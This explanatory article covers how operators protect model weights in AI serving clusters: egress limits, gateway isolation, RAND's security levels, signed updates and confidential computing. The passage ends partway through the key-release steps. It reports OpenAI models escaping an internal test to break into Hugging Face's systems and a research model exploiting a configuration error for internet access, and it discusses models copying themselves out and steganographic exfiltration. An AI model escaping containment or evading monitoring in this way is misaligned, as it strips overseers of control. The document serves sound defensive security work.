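# Securing AI inference clusters against weight theft: ingress, egress and the risk that remains

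## Model weights, tokens and the servers that produce answers

An inference cluster (or serving cluster) is a group of computers that hold a trained AI model and run it to answer users' requests. The most valuable data on those computers is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model without the owner's involvement. Operators therefore want to keep the weights from leaving machines that exchange data with the public all day. Most methods for doing this come from ordinary computer security, and a few apply only to language models.

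### The weights and what a copy is worth

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a long series of matrix multiplications, and outputs a prediction of what text should follow. The weights are the numbers in those matrices. Training adjusts them in small steps, over a vast amount of text, until the predictions become good. The operator then normally leaves them fixed and uses the same weights for every user.

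The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. For example, 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 1.8 × 10¹² × 16 = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive, but it is a lot to send over a network unnoticed. Most secrets are far smaller, including the source code and dissidents' emails that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, contrasts with weights in its essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. As the American research organisation RAND pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), an engineer could even memorise a model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, and leave the building with it. Nobody could memorise trillions of weights.

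The weights are worth stealing because a thief gets the model without paying to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions. According to RAND, the thief still needs computers to run the model and its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Running the model cost an estimated half a cent or less, as of 2024, for every 750 words or so of text.

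The owner also loses control over what people do with the model. It can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts only on its own servers. Someone with the weights can remove the safeguards and distribute the altered model widely, and the owner cannot recall it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Yet in 2024 RAND pointed to at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of models that were among the best of their day. The two statements are consistent only if a leak does not count as a theft. The lack of documented thefts offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

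### One request, there and back

When a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, the question travels over the internet to a gateway, a server that stands between users and the machines with the weights. The gateway checks the user's account and forwards the question to an inference server, where specialised chips (usually GPUs) have the weights loaded in memory. The chips compute an answer, which the inference server sends back to the user through the gateway. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the gateway, which it calls the API server, is the inference server's only contact with the outside world.

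An operator can encrypt the weights in storage, but the chips have to multiply the actual numbers, so both the weights and the user's text must be decrypted during use. Homomorphic encryption allows computing directly on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that inference needs. An operator can instead shield the memory that holds the decrypted weights.

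Before the arithmetic starts, software cuts the question into tokens, the units of text that the model works with. A token is often a word or part of one, and three words make about four tokens. The computation then has two phases:

- Prefill processes the whole prompt in a single pass, all tokens in parallel, and leaves behind a store of intermediate results (the key-value cache) for later steps to use.
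- Decoding produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token joins the end of the text, the model runs again on the longer text, and the loop continues until it produces a stop symbol or hits a length limit.

Prefill typically processes three to ten times as many tokens per second as decoding, according to Rinberg and colleagues. Prefill keeps the chips busy calculating, but in decoding they spend much of their time waiting for the cache to be read from memory again for each new token. Processing a finished answer therefore takes much less chip time than generating it, which matters for anyone who wants to check answers afterwards.

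### How the next token gets picked

A decoding step does not directly yield a token. It yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the high scorers dominate. Imagine a vocabulary of just three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Halve the temperature and the favourite rises to 0.867; double it and the favourite drops to 0.506, with the other two catching up. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token wins every time.

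At any higher temperature, the sampler chooses a token at random. One common method, used by Hugging Face's software, lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. In the example at temperature 1, the first token's stretch runs from 0 to 0.665 and the second's from 0.665 to 0.910, so a draw of 0.70 picks the second token. At temperature 0.5, the same draw would have picked the first. Other serving programs, such as vLLM, use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random amount to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the largest total. Over many draws, the two methods pick any given token at the same rate.

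A pseudorandom generator computes the random numbers from a starting number, called the sampling seed, and the token's position in the answer. If the model, prompt, settings and seed are the same, the answer should be the same every time.

In practice it nearly does. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and a busy server may add numbers in a different order from a quiet one because it processes users' requests in batches of varying size. The difference usually doesn't affect the output, but it can. If the draw is 0.6652 and rounding moves the boundary between the first two tokens from 0.66524 to 0.66519, the draw falls on the other side of the boundary. The sampler then picks a different token, and everything after it may change too. Rinberg and colleagues queried OpenAI's service with fixed seeds and found that, across thousands of completions,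 these divergences were sparse and concentrated at a few token positions. An attacker can still hide data in this small remaining variation.

### Who would try

Data entering the cluster is ingress, and data leaving it is egress. Users' prompts and the answers to them make up most of the obvious traffic, but software updates, administrators' commands and logs also cross the boundary. Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the owner's control, whether over a network or on a physical drive.

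Criminals outside the company have to break in, and they mostly care about money. State intelligence services can spend far more than any plausible ransom would repay, and can supplement hacking with human agents, intercepted communications and legal cover. Insiders have smaller budgets and are often less skilled at hacking, but they already have inside access. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

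The model itself is a newer entry on the list of attackers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from an industry task force, treat models that may try to copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat". They think defences against states cover much of the same ground, and their draft has no measures specific to this attacker yet. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a later incident that makes the idea seem less far-fetched. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. The models had got out of an internal test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. No OpenAI weights were stolen, but operators who plan only for human attackers leave out this kind of attack.

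### RAND's five security levels

To say how secure a cluster is, one has to say against whom. RAND built its scale on that basis, after interviews with 32 experts and a catalogue of 38 ways to get at weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker with a rough headcount and budget:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, comparable to one person with limited expertise, a few days and up to 1,000 dollars.
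- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, comparable to one capable person working for several weeks with up to 10,000 dollars.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates, comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million dollars, as well as insiders.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, comparable to 100 specialists with a year, up to 10 million dollars and the resources of a state.
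- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years and up to a billion dollars.

The levels are cumulative, and the wording is more cautious at the top because RAND's experts disagreed fundamentally about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

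A June 2024 revision changed the acknowledgements, formatting and one appendix, but not the definitions of the five levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about protecting the ideas behind models, reprints the levels unchanged. It calls them WSL1 to WSL5 when they apply to weights, to distinguish them from a parallel scale for ideas.

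In 2024 RAND wrote of the top security level, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." By August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described an SL5 facility for running models that operators could already build with proven technology, under conditions that include limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Thiergart and colleagues go further and cut their SL5 network off from outside networks entirely; it supports development, training and internal use. Neither design is well suited to a chatbot with millions of customers.

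Companies do not publish where they stand on the scale. Lisa Thiergart, the first author of that draft, guessed in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. This is one informed person's estimate, but it is reasonably consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reports that some developers commit to security against crime syndicates and insiders while others have made no public commitment.

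### The outlet next to the weights

An inference server holds the model's weights in memory and must also send answers to outside users. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that traffic in and out of a provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. If 300 gigabytes go out daily, twelve days of outgoing traffic equal the 3.6 terabytes of the example model. The operator can cap this traffic with an egress limit, but the limit can't be zero because users must receive their answers. Anyone who controls the server can therefore try to send the weights out under the cap by hiding them in answers that look normal, a technique called steganography.

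## How securing a serving cluster differs from securing a training cluster

A model spends weeks or months in a training cluster before it reaches an inference server, and the two use much the same kinds of chips. The weights are worth nearly as much to a thief during training, at least towards the end of the run. But a training cluster has no customers waiting for answers, and this explains most of the differences in how operators can protect the two kinds of cluster.

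### Traffic, copies and staff

A developer chooses what goes into a training cluster, mostly text collected in advance and the developer's own code. An attacker can still plant text on the web that corrupts a model trained on it. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of such material an open research problem, and their draft has developers hold all outside data in a staging area until software and people have checked it. A serving cluster can't hold prompts for this kind of review, because it takes them from anyone with an account and has to respond within seconds. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the American standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) place the gateway for these prompts in an outward-facing "access zone", which they consider more exposed than the same zone in a scientific supercomputer.

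A training cluster only needs to send out some logs and progress charts, and the finished weights once at the end. Most of its traffic is internal, because thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists this internal traffic as a gap in existing standards, which concentrate on traffic crossing the data centre's boundary. But the low outgoing traffic makes weight theft easier to detect. An outgoing transfer of several hundred gigabytes would look unusual in a training cluster, whereas a serving cluster may send that much on an ordinary day.

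Training reads its data in large batches on a schedule the developer sets, while a serving cluster handles many small requests at once, and its load varies with customer demand.

Both kinds of cluster hold many copies of the weights. During training, the software frequently saves checkpoints, which are full copies of the unfinished model's weights. Early checkpoints are of limited use to a thief, but every copy in a serving cluster is the finished model. A model the size of the 3.6-terabyte example doesn't fit on one chip, so a group of chips holds each copy, and a popular service runs many such groups. The weights stay loaded for as long as the company offers the model. In one common setup that Microsoft describes, the serving software also downloads the weights every time it starts. That requires a central store that all the servers can read, and RAND advises operators to isolate such storage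 from outside access.

Staffing is easier to secure on a serving cluster than on a training cluster. Thiergart and colleagues name four kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), research into the model's inner workings, and inference. Serving customers requires only inference. A small operations team can run it with fixed software and never open the weight files, whereas researchers constantly change their code and like to have easy access to the model. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expected companies to do this less.

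Downtime is expensive for both kinds of cluster, but training is easier to pause than serving. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. The run can then continue from its last checkpoint without anyone outside noticing. Developers can also pause training for security reasons. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks to tighten security, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It also expects its teams to pause any monitored activity that sets off a top-priority alarm, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company could hardly apply that rule to a service with millions of customers, so whoever is on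 duty at a serving cluster has a strong reason to keep it online while they investigate.

### Clouds and regions

Companies often serve a model from data centres they don't own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two arrangements. In one, the model's owner rents machines, storage and networks from a cloud company and builds its own service on them. In the other, the cloud company runs the service, as with Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI. Either way, another company's staff maintain the machines that hold the weights. If that company also runs the gateway, the owner can't enforce an egress limit itself and has to require one by contract.

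Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes a partial remedy called secure enclaves, which are protected areas in the hardware whose contents even the cloud company should be unable to read. An enclave shields the weights in memory but doesn't limit what can leave the cluster in the model's answers.

Serving from several regions reduces delay for users, but each region needs its own staff, outside connection and copies of the weights. Because the copies are identical, an attacker can take a different part from each site, so separate egress limits add up. Rinberg and colleagues give an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can intervene. For the 3.6-terabyte model, that is 360 megabytes per server.

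Serving sites never need to exchange weights with each other. The operator delivers each new version once, possibly on an encrypted drive, and after that no server has a legitimate reason to send weights anywhere.

### Can an operator disconnect the weights?

The safest place for the weights would be a network with no outside connection at all. The argument that serving can't have this, while training can, goes roughly like this:

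1. Serving needs a permanent outbound channel to people the operator has no reason to trust.
2. Such a channel can carry the weights.
3. Training needs no such channel.
4. So an operator can isolate a training cluster in a way that it can't isolate a serving cluster.

A cluster needs an outbound channel to serve outside customers, but not to run inference. Microsoft explains how to run models on clusters with no outbound network access, either by packing the weights into the software package or by putting them on a private file share beforehand. The sealed SL5 network that Thiergart and colleagues propose also runs inference, for staff who work inside it. So a ministry can disconnect a model that it uses only in its own building, but a company that sells answers to the public can't.

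If a thief could use every outgoing byte, sending the weights through this channel would take twelve days for the example model and about one day for the smaller model and busier service that Rinberg and colleagues use. In practice a thief could use far fewer bytes, because customers still have to get usable answers and the stolen data has to fit around them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on upload limits, thinks it would be hard to tamper with a large share of the traffic for long without someone noticing. A thief who can use 1 percent of the bytes would need 1,200 days, more than three years, to steal the example model, and by then it may no longer be worth having.

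The third claim was close to true when training used a fixed text dataset. Changes in how developers train and use their models have since made it the weakest part of the argument.

Even if all three claims hold, they only rule out complete disconnection. An operator can still narrow the channel and measure what passes through it. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of traffic in both directions at their gateways.

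### Advantages on each side

A serving cluster only has to take in text, run the model and send out text, so the operator can forbid anything this doesn't require. The outgoing cable also has a simple task, and Greenblatt suggests monitoring it with several independent devices, some made by unusual manufacturing methods, so that a hidden flaw in one wouldn't affect the others. The prompts don't have to be sent back out, because the user-facing machines already have them.

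The content of the answers is also unusually predictable, although their volume isn't. With a fixed sampling seed, an honest server has almost no freedom in what it outputs, so data hidden in an answer has to show up as a deviation from what the model would have written. Rinberg and colleagues base their defence on this. An engineer's log files and the web requests of an AI agent doing research seem to have no comparable property.

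The size of the weights helps the defender too, since under a tight limit a thief has to stay hidden for weeks or months.

The attacker's main advantage is that a serving cluster has to answer requests from strangers. Anyone can open accounts and send huge numbers of permitted requests, each a chance to look for flaws in the serving software. The operator already allows responses to leave the cluster. An attacker who has taken over a server can therefore send stolen data in responses to an ordinary customer account, and no unfamiliar destination will appear in the network logs. Since all the servers hold the same weights, the attacker can start with whichever one is easiest to break into.

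### Training that looks like serving

Developers now follow the reading phase with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call these attempts rollouts, and the model produces them by inference, one token at a time, as it would in a chatbot.

Rollouts take up most of the work in RL training. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that in one RL task, rollouts took 71 percent of the time, scoring 7 percent and weight updates 22 percent. *SortedRL* (2026) puts rollouts at up to 70 percent of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens. The share can be higher for agents, which act over many steps. It was about 95 percent in the training runs behind *Selective Rollout* (2026).

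Training rollouts also produce a large amount of text. For a model with 32 billion weights, *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives about 8,000 attempts per training step as typical. If every attempt ran to 16,000 tokens, one step would produce 128 million tokens, or roughly half a gigabyte of text. *SortedRL* reports that the rollouts for one step take 15 to 20 minutes in a model of this size, so a day's text could come to tens of gigabytes. The model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so within a few days the run could produce more text than it would take to carry the model's weights.

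But none of that text has to leave the building, because the prompts come from the developer's own list and the programs that score the output can run on site. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey focused on speed, notes that rollouts use the same inference programs as public services but describes the work as "not ordinary serving". The distinction also holds for security. Public serving is hard to isolate because its tokens go to outside users, and RL on its own doesn't require sending tokens to them.

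RL makes activity inside the cluster harder to monitor. Developers increasingly run rollouts and weight updates at the same time on separate machines, according to *ReFlow* (2026). The updated weights must then be copied repeatedly from one group of machines to the other. An alarm for any large transfer of weights between running machines would rarely go off by mistake in a serving cluster, but these routine copies would trigger it constantly in an RL cluster.

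Agents that use the web are a bigger problem for the claim that training needs no outside channel. OpenAI's research clusters evidently allowed some internet access. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company paused frontier-model inference in those clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed the work piece by piece behind stronger barriers. Even so, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. When training resumed in October, the models used a stored version of the web instead of the live one, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

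So training had more contact with the outside world than the simple argument assumes, and barriers that OpenAI had just strengthened still had a hole. But the company could cut the connection and carry on training, whereas it can't serve customers without a live connection to them.

### Several sites and internal users

Training across several sites needs fast outgoing links, because the sites have to keep their copies of the model in step. They typically do this by exchanging gradients, which are lists of corrections with one number for each weight. A link that can carry full gradients quickly can carry the weights just as quickly. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose confining each "Weight Enclave", the isolated part of the network that holds the weights, to a single building. Hardware would limit how much data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted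 drives. They acknowledge that this could make multi-site training infeasible and speculatively suggest carrying the corrections between sites on drives once a day.

Training is harder to isolate than serving in this respect. But the developer owns both ends of the training link, so encryption can protect the traffic between them if the equipment can withstand attack by a state, which the draft lists as an open question. In serving, the customer is at the other end, and encryption doesn't help if that customer is the thief.

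Internal use probably weakens this contrast the most. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI automates more research, the best models will create more of their value inside the company and less by serving customers. OpenAI was already treating internal deployments and large RL runs as its highest-risk workloads, because they can combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it had stopped both internal use and RL training of its most advanced models, and restarted both in October. The public cluster may therefore not hold the weights that a state would most like to steal.

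A company's researchers need answers from the model just as customers do, and those answers have to leave the machines that hold the weights. But the company can control researchers more closely, by vetting them, making them work in a guarded building and deciding what they see. For example, the SL5 draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment, for a less capable model to carry out elsewhere. Internal serving is easier to restrict than public serving, but much harder to restrict than training on a fixed set of text.

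### Separate and nested data centres

A developer can restore some of the old contrast between training and serving clusters by putting them in separate data centres, as suggested by Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert. The training site could have even tighter upload limits than the serving site, since nobody outside depends on its output. When training ends, staff would physically carry the weights to the serving site.

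He offers this for cases where training and serving are very distinct phases. RL doesn't end that separation, because the rollouts can run at the training site. Frequent updates add to the burden, since a company that revises its model every week needs a secure delivery every week to every region where it serves the model. If it uses a third-party cloud, the delivery ends in a building it doesn't control. The drive is also an obvious target for theft in transit, although encryption helps a great deal if the key travels separately.

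For internal use, Greenblatt proposes three data centres nested inside one another. The inner one holds the weights and generates the tokens, the intermediate one has the servers on which approved researchers work, and the outer one communicates with customers. Separate upload limits apply to everything that leaves the inner centre and to what leaves the intermediate one. Suppose a researcher wants the model's average score on a million test questions. The answers go to the intermediate centre, where a program marks them, and only the average has to go any further. Greenblatt would also subsidise customers who use the model heavily to run their programs in the intermediate centre, if their data can stay there.

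The SL5 draft describes a similar layout, with the Weight Enclaves inside a wider sealed network for staff and for experiments run by AI. This layout has no outer layer because the cluster has no public customers.

Researchers need a lot of output, so the limit between the inner and intermediate centres will probably have to be fairly loose. An attacker who controls machines in both could move the weights to the intermediate centre comparatively quickly. They would still have to get the weights through the stricter limit to the outside, or past the guards on a drive, which would give the operator a second chance to catch them. For a public service, this arrangement keeps internal traffic off the outside connection, so the operator can set that connection's limit according to what customers' answers need.

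## Ingress: protecting the path from user requests to the weights

Thieves have to control a machine near the weights before they can use the outside connection. For someone who doesn't work at the company and can't get into the building, customer requests are the obvious place to start.

The risk from user requests lies in the software that receives them, unpacks them, decodes any attached files and queues them for the chips. If one of these programs has an exploitable bug, an attacker can build a request that makes it run their code. This gives the attacker a foothold, meaning a machine inside the cluster that they control. The text of a prompt can't extract the weights through the model alone, because the model's computation doesn't give it a copy of its own weights to output.

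Breaking into a machine helps a thief only if that machine holds the weights or can reach one that does. The operator therefore wants as little code as possible to handle outside requests, and most of that code to run on machines without weights. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying of persistent attackers that "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is all the code an attacker can reach, and if there is enough of it, a patient attacker will eventually find a bug. Removing code therefore tends to do more good than fixing bugs one at a time.

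### A gateway without weights

The gateway must be reachable from the internet, so an operator should plan for a break-in. It doesn't need the weights to do its job, so it can run on its own machines, with no copy of the weights, no password for the storage that holds them, and no way to contact an inference server except by submitting a request. Someone who takes over such a gateway can read customers' conversations but still has to break into another machine to get the weights. At SL3 and above, RAND asks for this kind of separation by barring machines that store weights from also running less secure applications.

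The next barrier is the format of the messages that the gateway may forward. An inference server needs only a list of token numbers, a maximum answer length and a few settings such as temperature. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, every entry in the list must be a whole number from 0 to 199,999. The server can reject anything else, which takes less code than trying to repair it. The server must make these checks itself, even if the gateway has already made them, because an attacker who controls the gateway can switch the gateway's checks off.

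At SL4, RAND calls for every connection between the weights and the outside world to pass through specialised hardware, no longer through general-purpose computers. This hardware can't run arbitrary code and supports only a simple set of requests. A bug in it could still let a bad message through, but an attacker would find it much harder to use the device itself as a foothold.

Customers also attach PDFs, photographs and spreadsheets, and the programs that decode these formats are long and complicated and have often had security flaws. An operator can run the decoders on separate machines that have no weights and no network access beyond a narrow link for handing over results. For a photograph, the result is a grid of pixel values with a fixed maximum size. An attacker who sends a malicious image may still take over the decoder, but will find little there except that image if the operator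 wipes the machine between customers. For the same reason, if the model runs code or opens web pages for a user, that work belongs on a different machine from the weights.

RAND also recommends filtering requests by content, for example with a separate model that detects and blocks attempts to manipulate the main one. It considers such AI-specific measures less reliable than most of its other recommendations. That seems right for this purpose, because a strict format excludes attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a filter may fail to recognise.

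### Attacks on gateways

Attackers are already breaking into gateways, although the known cases involve a different kind from the one in front of a developer's own weights. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that sits between a company's applications and model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It holds the keys the company uses to access those providers' models, but usually no valuable weights.

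In September 2026 the security company Wiz published a scan of LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default administrator key or required no login, according to Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the count as 294 out of 3,074. Wiz then used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search LiteLLM's source code, and found flaws that could give an attacker full control of the machine. In some tests the researchers could then reach the gateway operator's cloud account. A month later, Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reported on two high-risk flaws in LiteLLM.

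Criminals had been at work before that. Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins in August, each against a different kind of AI software:

- In a LiteLLM gateway, the attackers collected passwords and provider keys, copied records from its database, set up lasting access and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency.
- In RAGFlow, a program that lets models search a company's documents, they altered the software so that it sent them any new provider keys that users entered.
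- In Kestra, which runs automated workflows, they searched neighbouring programs for passwords and again installed mining software.

These attackers all seem to have wanted credentials and free computing power, as criminals usually do, rather than weights. A frontier developer's gateway is also presumably better maintained than the average LiteLLM installation. But the cases show that an attacker who controls a gateway can quickly take over other systems if the gateway stores the keys to them.

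Microsoft advises protecting gateways as strictly as an organisation's most sensitive stores of secrets. Operators should keep the management pages off the internet, store provider keys in a dedicated service and give each team its own key with a spending limit. For a company that serves its own model, the equivalent rule is that no key on the gateway should give access to the weight storage. The gateway's outgoing connections also need filtering. In the LiteLLM case, the malicious program had several ways to send out what it had collected, so if the company's filters blocked one, it could try another.

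### The code that touches the weights

An inference server has to hold the weights, so the operator can protect them only by limiting what else runs on the server and what its software can do.

Serving programs such as vLLM are large because they support many models, chips and features, and they have had serious flaws. In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed bugs in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server that together could have let someone without an account take over the server, including the models on it. That November, another security company, Oligo, reported that several inference programs, including vLLM, unpacked internal messages in the same unsafe way because developers had copied code from one project to another. The makers fixed these flaws, but the copying is still worrying, because an operator that runs two different serving programs in the hope that one attack won't work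 on both may find that they share the faulty code.

RAND recommends running less code. From SL3, software with access to the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible, all of it well established. By SL4, the operator also allows only programs on an approved list to run. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review for that list because each depends on so many other packages. Securing one, or writing a replacement, would take a very significant effort. This is easier for an operator that serves a single family of models on one type of chip, because it can delete most of what a general-purpose program supports.

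Even short code can expose the weights. Suppose a programmer adds a function, perhaps for debugging, that returns one weight when given its position in the model. It never copies the model, but anyone who can call it a million times a second could read out all 1.8 trillion weights of the example model in three weeks. RAND uses a similar case to explain why an interface must be hard to abuse, and not merely lack a command that exports the weights. RAND also gives a less obvious case, in which researchers who can run the model with any scoring formula and see the result can choose formulas that reveal the weights.

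RAND's preferred interface for public serving accepts text and returns only the output tokens or their scores. Researchers need more than that. For training and fine-tuning, RAND suggests two additional functions, which only trusted staff can call:

- One takes numerical inputs and returns the results of the model's final layer.
- The other takes corrections to those results and returns the corresponding corrections to the inputs.

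Neither function returns the weights themselves. People who need to run arbitrary code on the weights would have to do so in an environment with a tight cap on output or on an isolated network in a guarded room. RAND admits that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, meet none of these conditions. This is mostly a problem for research clusters, because a serving cluster can leave all that software out.

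To detect tampering, the operator can keep a gold image, which is a protected reference copy of all security-critical software. RAND recommends frequently comparing this copy with the software on running servers. Any difference needs an explanation, though it may be an honest mistake. Comparing files can miss an attacker whose instructions exist only in a running program's memory, since the attack may leave every file unchanged.

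### Administrators and the systems around them

Staff have to install, configure and repair servers, so each cluster has access points that bypass the gateway. An attacker who steals an administrator's login for one of them can get in without exploiting a software bug. Operators can put administrative traffic on a separate network that customer requests and ordinary office computers can't reach, and require staff to use dedicated devices for it.

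RAND would also keep the number of such people small. At SL3 it allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights under an output cap, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Permissions expire, and staff have to renew them. Copying the weights, for instance to open a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

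Changes to sensitive code need approval from at least two people. This protects against an outsider who has stolen one employee's account and against a dishonest employee, though operators still accept part of the risk from dishonest employees. RAND stresses that the rule is worthless if anyone can get around it, for example by using an emergency option that skips approval or by editing the files directly. An attacker who controls two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it in the same night. SL4 therefore adds a waiting period of about 24 hours to give other people time to notice the change and stop it.

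Outsiders can get into the systems surrounding a developer's cluster through business software from other companies. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic under the company's programme for outside researchers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported in October that Cathedral's AI agents had used such software to get into sales, personnel and IT systems. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems and said that the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

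The two companies disagree about what the test showed. Cathedral thinks ordinary business software is enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced companies. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the consequences for national security and didn't disclose all of its activity. It also says its own monitoring had flagged some of the intrusion before Cathedral reported it. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, without success.

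The test showed that the outer systems were weaker than Anthropic would have liked. It provides little evidence about how well office systems are separated from the weights, because Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the minimum and so may not have tried very hard to get further. A malicious intruder could have used the same messages to learn who administers the clusters and to write convincing emails to them. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post, said that outside applications with connections to company systems are a common and difficult problem, but that Anthropic could have handled it better.

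### Updates and model files

Software updates also enter the cluster from outside, and an attacker who can insert malicious code into an update may reach every server at once. The standard protection is a digital signature. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature for the update, and each server uses the matching public key to check the signature before installing the update. If someone has changed even one character of the update since it was signed, the check fails.

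A signature shows who released a file, but not whether the file is harmless. If an attacker gets a malicious change into the source code before the publisher signs the release, every server will accept it. SLSA, a widely used set of rules for recording how and where software was built, has a similar limitation. RAND recommends SLSA level 3 at SL4, but warns that it doesn't rule out tampering with the source code and doesn't cover the other packages that a program relies on. Each of those has to be checked separately.

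Checking updates carefully delays the repair of known flaws. RAND gives production systems 21 days to install security updates at SL2, and seven days for critical ones at SL3. The 24-hour wait at SL4 fits within that week if the operator reviews updates efficiently, but a flaw that criminals are already exploiting would stay open for at least a day. A small serving program also makes timely review easier, since it needs fewer updates and there is less to read in each one.

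Model files deserve the same suspicion as programs, because a model package often specifies software to run with the model. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak*, a 2024 report from its Unit 42 research team, demonstrated an attack using such a package on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. The researchers hid software in a model package and deployed it in their own test project, as an unsuspecting customer might do with a model from a public website. This let them copy all the other models in the project. Google has since fixed the flaws.

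The malicious model ran under an account that could only read data, but this was enough to steal the weights because read-only permissions do not prevent copying. Google's web console also had its export button disabled for customised language models, but the account could read the storage that held the extra weights from the customisation, so the researchers copied them from there. An operator can avoid this by giving each model's serving software access to that model only, and by having servers refuse any model file without a valid signature from the company's own release process.

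### Releasing the key only to approved servers

If attackers get past the defenses described so far and reach the storage or the building, encryption can limit what they get. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, an undated guide, recommends encrypting weights in storage and during transfer, and restricting access to staff whose roles require it. But the inference server still needs the decryption key, so a thief who can impersonate a server or replace its software gets both the key and the weights.

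Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. It uses secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, to hide the weights from other software on the machine and from the cloud company that owns it. A chip with such an enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software is running inside. A server then gets access to the weights roughly as follows:

1. The operator stores the weights in encrypted form and leaves the key with a key service on a different machine.
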